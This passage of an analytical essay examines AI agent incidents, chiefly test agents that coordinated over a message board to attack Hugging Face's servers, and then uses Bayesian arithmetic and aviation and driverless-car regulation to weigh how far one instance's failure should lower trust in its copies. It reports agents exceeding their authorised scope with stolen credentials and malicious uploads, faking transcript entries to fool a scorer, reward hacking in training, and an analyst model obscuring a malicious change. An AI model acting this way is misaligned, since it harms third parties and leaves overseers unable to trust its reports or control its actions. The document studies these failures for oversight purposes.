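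METR attributes about 95 per cent of the attackers to the research model and 5 per cent to Sol. It doesn't break down the agents that didn't join the attack by model, but the rate for each model can be roughly estimated from its other figures. A search for agents that had used the board returned 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from Sol. If 95 per cent of the 700 attackers ran the research model, about 665 of its 1,074 agents joined the attack, or 62 per cent. For Sol it would be about 35 of 122, or 29 per cent.

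This is only weak evidence that Sol was less willing, because the two groups may have differed in how long they ran and when they found the message board. Sol's agents also weren't acting alone. According to OpenAI, one repeated an attack that another agent had already carried out, and a second used a credential from the board. Neither report shows whether Sol would have attacked Hugging Face without the research model's agents.

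### Same weights, different conduct

The research model powered most of the agents that joined and most of those that didn't. These agents may not all have had identical weights, because OpenAI refers to a "family" of checkpoints (saved versions), and neither report specifies whether every agent ran the same one. METR believes that nearly all of the attackers, and perhaps all, had started with ExploitGym tasks. Their instructions told them to use one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. But the software they had to attack varied, and so did the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed them.

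OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board if they could reason for longer. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI says that the chance of joining the attack could also rise with task difficulty and reasoning length.

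Those patterns explain some of the variation, but neither report explains why agents in the same position behaved differently. METR had AI tools classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The tools labeled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 as mentioning helping other agents or the group. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully. It also doesn't report a similar analysis of the agents that stayed out, which may have had the same motives.

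METR does describe one agent that recognised that another was probably uploading malicious datasets and decided to avoid the activity. A second agent declined to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines on ethical grounds, but kept using stolen credentials. To explain such differences, researchers would need to compare agents that had the same checkpoint, task and reasoning allowance and had read the same messages. Even then, chance could explain some of the difference.

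The agents also influenced one another. The share of agents on the board that took part rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Another agent acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The 700 attackers are therefore far from 700 independent observations of the research model. If the first breakthrough had failed, very few agents might have attacked.

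### The group as a unit

Some of what happened is hard to attribute to any single agent. One agent started the main message board by asking for help with an impossible task. About ten hours later, a second agent with the same task but a larger reasoning allowance received the first agent's notes, then assigned work to hundreds of others. METR believes the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

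Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. Arbel and colleagues argue that a penalty works only if it reaches the unit that has the goals. If an agent will give up its own score to help others, penalising that instance may not deter it. But many of these agents believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. OpenAI had also trained the research model to collaborate. The sacrifices suggest that an agent's aims can extend beyond its own run, but they aren't good evidence that the agents regarded themselves as one individual.

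Keeping a record of each agent would have been possible, though laborious. The agents chose names for themselves, and METR matched 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to a likely author. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had signed 429 messages. Even so, one agent whose machine had reset found messages it had written but did not remember sending.

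The agents also faked entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR reviewed, misreporting which command an agent had run or what result it had received. The examples METR found were small trials, apparently meant to deceive the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. That seems to conflict with METR's finding, unless METR's transcripts came from different logs. Either way, a record keeper shouldn't rely solely on logs that the agent can alter.

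METR also had to rely on Sol, one of the models it was investigating, to analyse most of the transcripts, because they were too long for three people to read. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. METR noticed no outright lies from Sol, but could not rule them out.

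### AISI's 122 runs

Later that month, the UK's AISI ran the test in which agents targeted real people and organisations. Its *Incident Report* says AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some of their safety filters. According to AISI's technical paper, as quoted by Willison, the attempts failed and, as far as AISI knows, caused no real-world harm.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions and Sol took two, but comparing the models' rates requires the number of runs each had. AISI made 122 runs in all, and Cyber Daily quotes it as saying that they covered "several models". Neither that article nor Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* gives the number of runs for each model.

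Counting actions also exaggerates the difference if a single run can produce several. All 19 actions came from ten runs. If each run used one model, Sol's two actions came from one or two runs, and Mythos 5's came from the other eight or nine. The table shows the results for two invented ways of dividing the runs between the models.

| Runs per model | Mythos 5 runs with an unsanctioned action | Sol runs with an unsanctioned action |
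|---|---|---|
| 40 each | 20–22.5% | 2.5–5% |
| 100 for Mythos 5, 10 for Sol | 8–9% | 10–20% |

Under the first division Mythos 5 has the worse rate, and under the second Sol does.

The tasks might also have differed. AISI's announcement mentions one challenge, but the technical paper that Willison quotes mentions two. If Mythos 5 had mostly attempted the one that gave agents more reason to explore the internet, that would explain part of its total.

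### When different weights fail in similar surroundings

Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed breaches during tests in 2026, and several of the explanations blamed misconfigured tests. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that the Claude models involved were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Meta's and Google's disclosures both name the contractor Irregular.

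When different companies' models fail in one contractor's tests, the contractor's test environment should have its own record. Anyone planning to use the environment would learn more from that record than from separate entries under each model. OpenAI's servers should have one too, because earlier agents left keys there that made misconduct easier for a different internal model, which had taken no part in the original attack. On 19 July, agents running that model found the keys and used them to regain administrator access to the package server.

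A faulty environment doesn't rule out a problem with the weights, however. A misconfigured network can explain how an agent reached a real company but may not explain why it attacked, which depends partly on what the agent had reason to believe. If testers tell an agent to attack a fictional company and accidentally connect it to a real one, the agent may think it is still following instructions. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, nobody had explicitly told AISI's agents what they were forbidden to do online.

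The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a weaker excuse than a model that breached a real company because it mistook it for a simulated one. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the user had authorised only the target server, and METR found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of the task. Their conduct should therefore count more heavily against the weights.

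Different models may also fail in the same ways because companies train them similarly. OpenAI says that all current frontier language models sometimes earn rewards by cheating. Its review of the research model's training found that the model had increasingly searched its surroundings for unauthorised tools, and that training had sometimes rewarded this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all major AI companies. If training is the common cause, fixing one test environment will prevent one kind of escape but leave the tendency in place.

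### Where the responses fell

Most of the responses applied to something broader than an instance. The entries for the Hugging Face intrusion come mainly from OpenAI's report, and those for AISI from Pinsent Masons. The last entry comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| Incident | Response | Unit affected |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and removed the package server from its test environment | Test environment |
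| Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI shut down the research model's family and models derived from it | Class of models |
| AISI's tests | AISI ended the tests and quarantined the environments | Test environment |
| AISI's tests | AISI disabled access to the tested models for all users | Several models |
| Anthropic's breaches | Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Class of environments |

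For Meta and Google, naming Irregular put at least part of the responsibility on a contractor, a company that can be held to account in ways a test environment cannot.

OpenAI also drew blame. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. In one example from OpenAI's report, responders on 27 June traced suspicious activity to agents that were using the package server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. That decision belongs in the company's record because the same procedures could have let a different model continue. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, but its chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach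 of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Sol remained publicly available, although some of its instances had joined the attack. OpenAI's main defence is that customers use a different deployed system. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it found that its production system prompt and harness could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If that holds for Sol, the risk to a business such as the bicycle shop is much lower than the July transcripts suggest. But OpenAI doesn't name the model it tested, and the reported reduction may be the best result rather than a typical one.

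Shutting down the research model stopped it from doing further harm but also made its conduct harder to explain. METR couldn't query the model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Without access, nobody can put fresh copies in the same position to see how many refuse, or find out whether the production prompt would have stopped them.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum's page for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* asked for the name of the agent that refused to take part, so that people could honour and remember it. Naming it would credit an instance whose run is over. Anyone trying to predict how other copies will behave needs that refusal recorded under the weights the agent ran on, alongside the hundreds of runs in which agents had a similar opportunity and joined in.

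## How far one instance's misconduct should lower trust in the others

On a busy Saturday, one of Robin's forty instances falsely promises a refund. The other thirty-nine have the same weights, prompt and scaffold, so the bicycle shop has to decide whether to keep them running. The failure is evidence about all of them, but its strength depends largely on what the shop already knew. The numbers in the examples below are invented unless a source is given.

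### Updating on one failure

Instances with the same configuration share a rate of misconduct, which nobody knows exactly. Statisticians often describe this kind of uncertainty with a Beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which works much like a record of *a* runs with misconduct and *b* clean runs. The expected rate is *a* / (*a* + *b*), so someone who starts with Beta(1, 999) expects misconduct in 0.1 per cent of runs.

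Each failure adds one to a, and each clean run adds one to b. If the next run fails, the belief becomes Beta(2, 999), and the expected rate rises to 2/1,001, or about 0.2 per cent. The new figure applies to every copy, including those that have done nothing wrong. About 1,000 clean runs would then bring the expected rate back to 0.1 per cent.

The estimated rate won't always double. A shop that also expects 0.1 per cent, but has a tenth as much evidence, would start from Beta(0.1, 99.9), and one failure would raise its estimate to about 1.1 per cent. With ten times as much evidence instead of a tenth, it would start from Beta(10, 9,990), and its estimate would rise only to 0.11 per cent. The same false promise should therefore alarm a shop that launched Robin last week far more than one that has watched the same configuration for a year.

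### When one failure is almost conclusive

A Beta distribution spreads belief smoothly over many possible rates. Sometimes the real question is whether the weights are sound or defective, with little in between. Suppose the shop is 95 per cent sure that Robin's weights are sound and misbehave once in a million runs, and gives a 5 per cent chance to a defect that causes misconduct once in a hundred. After one failure, Bayes' rule compares how likely each explanation was to produce it:

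defective: 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

sound: 0.95 × 0.000001 = 0.00000095

The first number is 99.8 per cent of the total, so the shop should now be almost certain that the weights are defective. It should also raise the rate of misconduct it expects on the next run of any copy, from about 0.05 per cent to 1 per cent.

A long clean record before the failure makes a defect much less likely. Defective weights would have only about one chance in 23,000 of getting through 1,000 relevant runs without misconduct (0.99 to the power of 1,000), so if the failure comes after such a streak, the probability of a defect is only about 2 per cent. After 500 clean runs it would be 78 per cent. Even the 2 per cent figure still implies an expected misconduct rate of about one in 4,500, far above one in a million. The shop should also consider explanations that it left out, such as a new model behind an old alias.

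The clean conversations count in Robin's favour only if a defect could have appeared in them. Suppose a model with defective weights gives in only to insistent customers and otherwise behaves exactly like a sound one. A polite conversation about tyre sizes is then equally likely to go well whether or not the weights are defective, so even a million such conversations would leave the odds of a defect unchanged. If only ten of the 1,000 clean conversations involved an insistent customer, a defective model had a 90 per cent chance of passing all ten, and one failure would still make a defect 99.8 per cent likely.

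Real models can be this sensitive to circumstances. The GPT-4o model trained on poisonous fish recipes gave some misaligned answers about a fishing trip but none about a road trip. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that even innocent rewording of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats the probability of a rare behavior as a property of a model together with a specified mix of prompts, not of the model alone.

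Clean safety tests may also be less relevant than they look. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts of its own conversations into tests and real use. It classified at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38 per cent of the real conversations. This doesn't prove that a model behaves better when it recognises a test, but if it does, even a thousand clean tests could be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use.

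### Why raw counts penalise popular models

Even a sound model will eventually misbehave if enough people use it. If it misbehaves in one run in 10,000, the chance of at least one incident in 10,000 independent runs is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63 per cent. In 100 runs it is 1 per cent. A rival that misbehaves ten times as often but has had only 100 runs has about a 90 per cent chance of having no incidents. Someone who compared only the number of incidents would usually choose the worse model.

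Angell and colleagues likewise point out that a deployed model that answers a million queries a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of harm each time, will give one harmful answer a day on average. A newspaper could report an incident every week even if the model were no worse than its makers claimed.

Testers can underestimate risk by giving a model too few opportunities to misbehave. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When they took only each model's most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. They then sampled 10,000 answers to each request with ordinary randomness. At least one of the 10,000 answers was harmful for 74 per cent of the requests to Llama and 63.9 per cent of those to Qwen. The larger sample therefore also revealed a difference of about ten percentage points between two models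 that had scored the same when judged on one answer per request.

### When many runs amount to a few

The calculations so far treat runs as independent. If agents read the same message or work in the same faulty environment, several failures may have one cause. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) derives it for teams of AI agents. If each of n agents fails with probability p, and runs are independent, the variance of the observed failure rate is p(1 − p)/n. If every pair of outcomes has correlation ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. An independent sample with the same variance would have this size:

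effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 1,200 agents and a correlation of 0.5, the effective size is 1,200/600.5, or about two. A correlation of 0.1 would give about ten, and 0.01 about 92. Adding agents soon stops helping, because the effective size can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. The formula is exact when every pair is equally correlated and an approximation when some agents influence each other more than others.

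A correlation of 0.5 is not extreme for language models. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated the same items ten times each. On one benchmark, the correlation between repeated ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Using different models doesn't necessarily help much. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models had a correlation of about 0.52. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges from seven model families was worth about two independent votes. These studies measured judgements, not misconduct, and none of them gives the correlation among the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

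The choice matters for that incident, in which about 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack. Starting from a Beta(1, 999) prior, counting every agent separately raises the expected rate of misconduct to 32 per cent. Counting them as two observations, with the same proportion of failures, raises it to only 0.22 per cent. A shop that wants to predict behaviour in ordinary conversations should use an estimate much closer to the second figure. But anyone planning to give hundreds of these agents impossible tasks and a shared message board should expect most of them to join an attack, as they did last time.

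Runs that share weights are not necessarily redundant. If Robin talks to 1,000 unrelated customers, each conversation adds evidence about the copies' shared rate of misconduct. Correlation becomes a problem when the runs also take place in the same circumstances, because the record then contains little evidence of how the copies behave in others.

### Forecasting failures that haven't happened

A shop learns nothing from a record of failures until something fails. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to learn more from the runs without failures. For each query, they estimate an elicitation probability, the chance that the model will show a given behavior if someone sends that query once. If two queries both got harmless answers, but one has an elicitation probability of 5 per cent and the other of one in a billion, the first was a near miss.

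The chance of at least one failure across n queries follows from these probabilities:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

One query with a 50 per cent chance of eliciting misconduct, among thousands with none, creates the same aggregate risk as 10,000 queries with a chance of about 0.007 per cent each. A developer could block the dangerous query in the first case but would have no single query to block in the second.

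The most dangerous queries in a large deployment may be too rare to appear in a small test, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and rank the queries by it. Under fairly general assumptions about extreme values, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly with the score once scores are high enough. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the size of the deployment.

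The researchers tested their forecasting method on attempts to get instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances from Claude models. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the most effective query among 10,000 to 90,000 would be to elicit the instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and it was too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method that assumed a normal distribution of scores was too low 72 per cent of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error, because they encourage a developer to release a model that isn't ready.

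Another of their experiments is closer to the shop's problem, since it kept the weights fixed and varied the operator's instructions. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants with different jobs and personalities, then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 in the harder cases, where no prompt in the test sample had made the misaligned choice more likely than not. This is decent evidence that a provider can use a sample of its customers' prompts to estimate how badly the same weights might behave under the rest, though a model's choice between two written options may differ from what it does with real tools.

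The method assumes that the test queries come from the same mix as later queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the mix changes, and their largest forecasts covered deployments at most a thousand times the size of the test. If a shop added bicycle hire next month, the forecast would have to cover queries of a kind that wasn't in the sample.

Later work mostly improves the estimates used in such forecasts. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correct for this by weighting each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. This matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, but it requires access to the model's weights. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes using its estimates for individual events in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

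Eshra and colleagues' method requires only a model's answers. It starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme behavior, varies them, and repeats. If each of three rounds keeps the top tenth, the remaining prompts represent about one in 1,000 of the original mix. The researchers found tendencies to produce extremely long answers in all twelve models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But because the prompts are artificial strings of words, the researchers present the probabilities as a standard for comparing models, not as estimates of how often customers will see the behavior.

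### Replaying an incident

After a failure, the shop can also rerun the same conversation with one layer changed and see whether the false promise disappears. If a clearer refund instruction removes it, the prompt was at least part of the cause.

One replay of each configuration is rarely enough. If the original failure was a one-in-1,000 accident, ten replays would almost certainly all be clean even if the system were unchanged, so the shop might wrongly conclude that its change had fixed the problem. Distinguishing a failure rate of one in 1,000 from one in 500 takes about 23,500 replays of each configuration, at the usual significance level and with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Replays are much more practical when the original circumstances made failure common.

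Williams and colleagues have used replay on a large scale to forecast misconduct rather than to assign blame. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had a newer model write the next reply. They did this for several releases in the GPT-5 series and compared the results with about 1.3 million deployment conversations. Among kinds of misconduct whose real rate changed by at least half, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time.

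Their largest error shows why a replay needs a control. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. From the replays, the researchers predicted this would happen in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, they had GPT-5.4 continue its own conversations in the replay environment. If the replay had been faithful, the rate would have matched the one in deployment. They then had it continue conversations that GPT-5.2 had begun, to see how much the older model's turns affected the rate.

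The replay environment was the main problem. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, which implies that the environment alone changed the calculator rate at least eightfold while the weights stayed the same. The two sources of error can also partly cancel, so a replay that reproduces the original failure rate may still be wrong about the cause.

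Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their conduct depends on files, websites and databases that have since changed. Robin might have promised the refund because the order system returned the wrong date that afternoon. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools that programming agents use. When that model had no extra information, a GPT-5.4 judge shown one real and one simulated run mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time. When it could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that date and records of past tool calls, the figure rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The judge may have missed differences that would matter in a particular incident, but the result suggests that keeping such records makes later investigation much easier.

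Outsiders can do a rougher version of this replay with public data. Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. But nobody can replay an incident on weights that are no longer available, which is why METR could not test OpenAI's research model after the Hugging Face attack.

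#### When the blame doesn't divide

Suppose the shop replays Robin's conversation 1,000 times in each of four configurations, with these results:

| Weights | Refund instruction | False promises |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Vague | 200 |
| Original | Clear | 10 |
| Replacement | Vague | 10 |
| Replacement | Clear | 10 |

Changing the instruction alone prevents 190 false promises, and so does changing the weights alone. Adding the two effects would give 380, more than the total number of failures. The promises came from the combination of a vague instruction and weights that resolve vagueness in the customer's favour. Splitting the 190 equally between them would be only a convention, because nothing in the replays supports that split over another. As in the Grok example, the failures should still count against the weights even if the shop fixes the instruction.

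Changing one layer at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose the prompt tells Robin to accept late returns and the scaffold also drops the customer's purchase date, and either fault is enough to produce the promise. Correcting only one of them leaves the rate at 200, so an investigator who tried each in turn and stopped there would wrongly conclude that neither was a cause. Testing every combination avoids this mistake, but two versions each of the weights, prompt, scaffold and safeguards make 16 combinations.

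#### How well the previous version predicts

The OpenAI study also compared its replays with simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it, which takes much less work. Replay was more accurate for 11 of 20 kinds of misconduct, but its average score was no better, and it did clearly better only where the rate had changed substantially. The predecessor's record was therefore a good guide for many kinds of misconduct, which supports discounting Robin's old record only lightly after a modest update. The shop should be more careful after larger changes, which Williams and colleagues exclude from their claims.

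They also found that misconduct rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, at least for the typical category. OpenAI had changed system prompts during those deployments, so the variation within them may have had little to do with the weights.

### What people infer from one failure

People don't usually calculate how far one agent's misconduct should lower their trust in others like it. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) tested how far such misconduct affects people's opinions of those other agents. In their first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, which was a person for some and a chatbot for others. In the immoral version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and colleagues got into trouble for poor work. In the neutral version, it installed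 ordinary software and did its job. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely the assistant, and assistants of that kind in general, were to act immorally.

The second experiment, with 684 people, told the same story about an assistant called Ezal and asked about all AIs and all humans. These were the average ratings of each group's tendency to act immorally:

| Group | After neutral story | After immoral story | Rise |
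|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first experiment) | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human assistants (first experiment) | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| AIs in general (second experiment) | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Humans in general (second experiment) | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

The difference between the two rises in the first experiment could easily be due to chance. In the second, opinion of AIs fell while opinion of humans barely moved, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and suggest that people see AIs as more like one another than humans are.

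It might also be reasonable. Participants had met thousands of people before they read about Ezal and already rated humans fairly likely to behave badly, so they had little reason to change their minds. Most had far less experience of AIs, so one story should change their views more. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people have too little experience of AI to hold settled views. The experiments can't separate this from prejudice, because the ratings aren't probabilities and there is no correct answer to compare them with. The second experiment also changed the name, the size of the group and the number of groups rated at once, so it doesn't show which change stopped the human's misconduct from affecting ratings of other humans.

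Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) asked people more directly for predictions in *Algorithmic Transference*, which reports 13 studies with 3,724 people, mostly about errors in government benefits. In one study, participants read that either an algorithm or an official in Arkansas had wrongly cut a disabled woman's hours of care. They then rated how likely another algorithm or official, in Kentucky, was to make mistakes. The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the official. The gap was about the same in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology. In another study, the gap was just as large among people who scored better on a test about AI.

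Two further experiments suggest that this is because participants assumed the two systems were related, and that they adjusted sensibly when told otherwise. When they read that states used different contractors and that their algorithms had little in common, the average for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a second official. Telling them that a person would make the final decision had a similar effect. People therefore seem to lack information about what the systems share, which a good track record could provide.

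The assumption still had a drawback, because people who read about a failed algorithm said they would be less likely to apply for benefits that another algorithm administered, even if they needed them. Longoni and colleagues consider it unlikely that different agencies' systems are much alike, because agencies build their own or hire different contractors. That was fair for the software they had in mind, but today two agencies with different contractors could easily rent the same language model.

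The kind of failure also affects how far people generalise from it. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) reports that people infer too much when AI fails at something humans find easy. A customer who sees Robin miscount the wheels on a tandem may wrongly conclude that it can't be trusted with the refund policy.

### Whether different models fail together

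People who distrust all AIs after one failure are overgeneralising only if the models are unrelated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random choice. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

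Coming from the same company raised agreement between models by only about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second, after allowing for accuracy and, on the second, other features such as shared architecture. More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even when different companies had built them with different designs. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models, but separate track records for them might really have been a single record.

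*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models shared some of their confident mistakes, but that comparison used only 46 questions, so it is weak evidence on its own.

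Agreement on wrong answers can exaggerate how often models fail together, because it ignores the questions that only one of them got wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter measure, which divides the number of questions where both models give the same wrong answer by the number where at least one is wrong. Suppose two models each miss 100 questions, 40 of which they both miss, and they give the same wrong answer to 30. They agree on 75 per cent of their shared mistakes, but the stricter measure is 30 out of 160, or 19 per cent. The stricter figure is more useful to a shop choosing a backup for Robin, because it also reflects how often the backup would have been right.

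A factual error by one model is therefore some reason to trust other companies' models less, especially if a misleading source or a badly worded question could have caused the same error in all of them. Models probably learn many of the same misconceptions from similar text. Misconduct is a weaker reason, because whether a model complies with a harmful request also depends on later training, which varies a great deal. Mistral 7B, for instance, complied far more readily than two Llama models in the test described earlier.

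The earlier calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the shop begins by thinking there is a 5 per cent chance that any given company's weights have the defect, and one instance of Robin then fails. Every copy of Robin's weights is now 99.8 per cent likely to have the defect. If defects at different companies are unrelated, the chance for a rival's model stays at 5 per cent. If a defect in one company's weights means a 30 per cent chance of the same defect in another's, the chance for the rival rises to about 30 per cent. Its expected rate of misconduct then rises from 0.05 to 0.3 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for Robin's copies. The 30 per cent is a guess, and agreement on exam questions is a poor substitute for it. A better estimate would come from giving many companies' models the same opportunities for misconduct and counting how often other models fail when one does.

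## How regulators treat one failure among identical machines

Regulators of aircraft and driverless cars often have to decide whether a fault in one machine is a reason to stop others like it. They usually explain their decisions publicly, so their cases show what evidence leads them to blame the design or the company rather than just the one machine.

### An aircraft's two records

Every airliner has its own history of flights, repairs and inspections. Its design has a separate record, based on the type certificate by which a regulator approves the design for every aircraft built to it. A mechanic's mistake in fitting a part belongs in that one aircraft's history, while a part that is likely to fail on any aircraft of that design is a fault in the type.

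Regulators respond to a fault in an aircraft type by issuing airworthiness directives, which order owners to inspect or repair the affected aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration's standard test is whether an unsafe condition is "likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design", as it determined in one directive on Boeing 737s (FAA, 2019). Owners must then comply separately for each aircraft. Under the European rules cited in EASA's *Suspension of Flight Operations* (2019), nobody may operate an aircraft without complying with the directives that apply to it.

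### How two crashes grounded the 737 MAX

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive about the flight-control software. According to Business Jet Traveler, the FAA warned that false readings from a sensor could make the software force the aircraft into a dive. The FAA therefore already treated the danger as one that other MAX aircraft shared, but it let them keep flying.

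When an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, regulators disagreed about how much evidence they needed before grounding the model. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, suspended flights on 12 March for "all serial numbers" of the two MAX models, although investigators did not yet know the exact causes. The FAA at first reaffirmed that the aircraft was safe while dozens of other countries grounded it, according to *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (Axios, 2019).

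The FAA changed its mind on 13 March because new evidence showed similarities between the Ethiopian and Lion Air crashes. Wreckage showed how the Ethiopian aircraft had been configured just after take-off, and refined satellite data showed its flight path. The FAA's *Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2019) grounded every MAX on the "possibility of a shared cause", so the agency needed evidence of a link, but not proof, to act.

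The grounding lasted 20 months, until the FAA's *Rescission of Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2020). Even after approving the corrected design, the FAA required corrective action on each existing aircraft before it flew again. Airlines also had to train pilots and carry out maintenance. Each aircraft's history then mattered again, because it showed whether that aircraft had received the repairs.

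Prosecutors dealt separately with Boeing's honesty. The company had signed an agreement to avoid trial on a charge of deceiving the FAA about the MAX. In May 2024, when the MAX had been flying again for more than three years, the U.S. Department of Justice told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement, according to the department's *United States v. Boeing Company*.

### Cruise and the missing footage

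California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) took Cruise's whole driverless fleet off the state's roads after one collision. Cruise was General Motors' driverless taxi company. On 2 October 2023, another vehicle struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, and she fell into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath it, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 mph.

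On 24 October, the California DMV (2023) suspended two of Cruise's permits after one of its driverless cars hit a pedestrian and failed to respond safely. The car had been operating under the permit for public service, but the department also suspended the permit for testing because it reasoned that Cruise's test cars might be unable to respond safely after hitting a pedestrian too.

The DMV also objected to Cruise's conduct after the crash. According to the DMV, Cruise met its officials the next day, showed them footage that ended when the car first stopped, and didn't mention the later movement. The officials learned of it from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. The DMV concluded that the omission had made it harder to assess the cars and had itself put the public at risk.

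That is a sensible reason for a broader response, because a regulator has to know where the fault occurs to limit a suspension to one software version or one kind of road, and much of that information comes from the company. Still, the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) says that Cruise could continue testing with a safety driver in the car.

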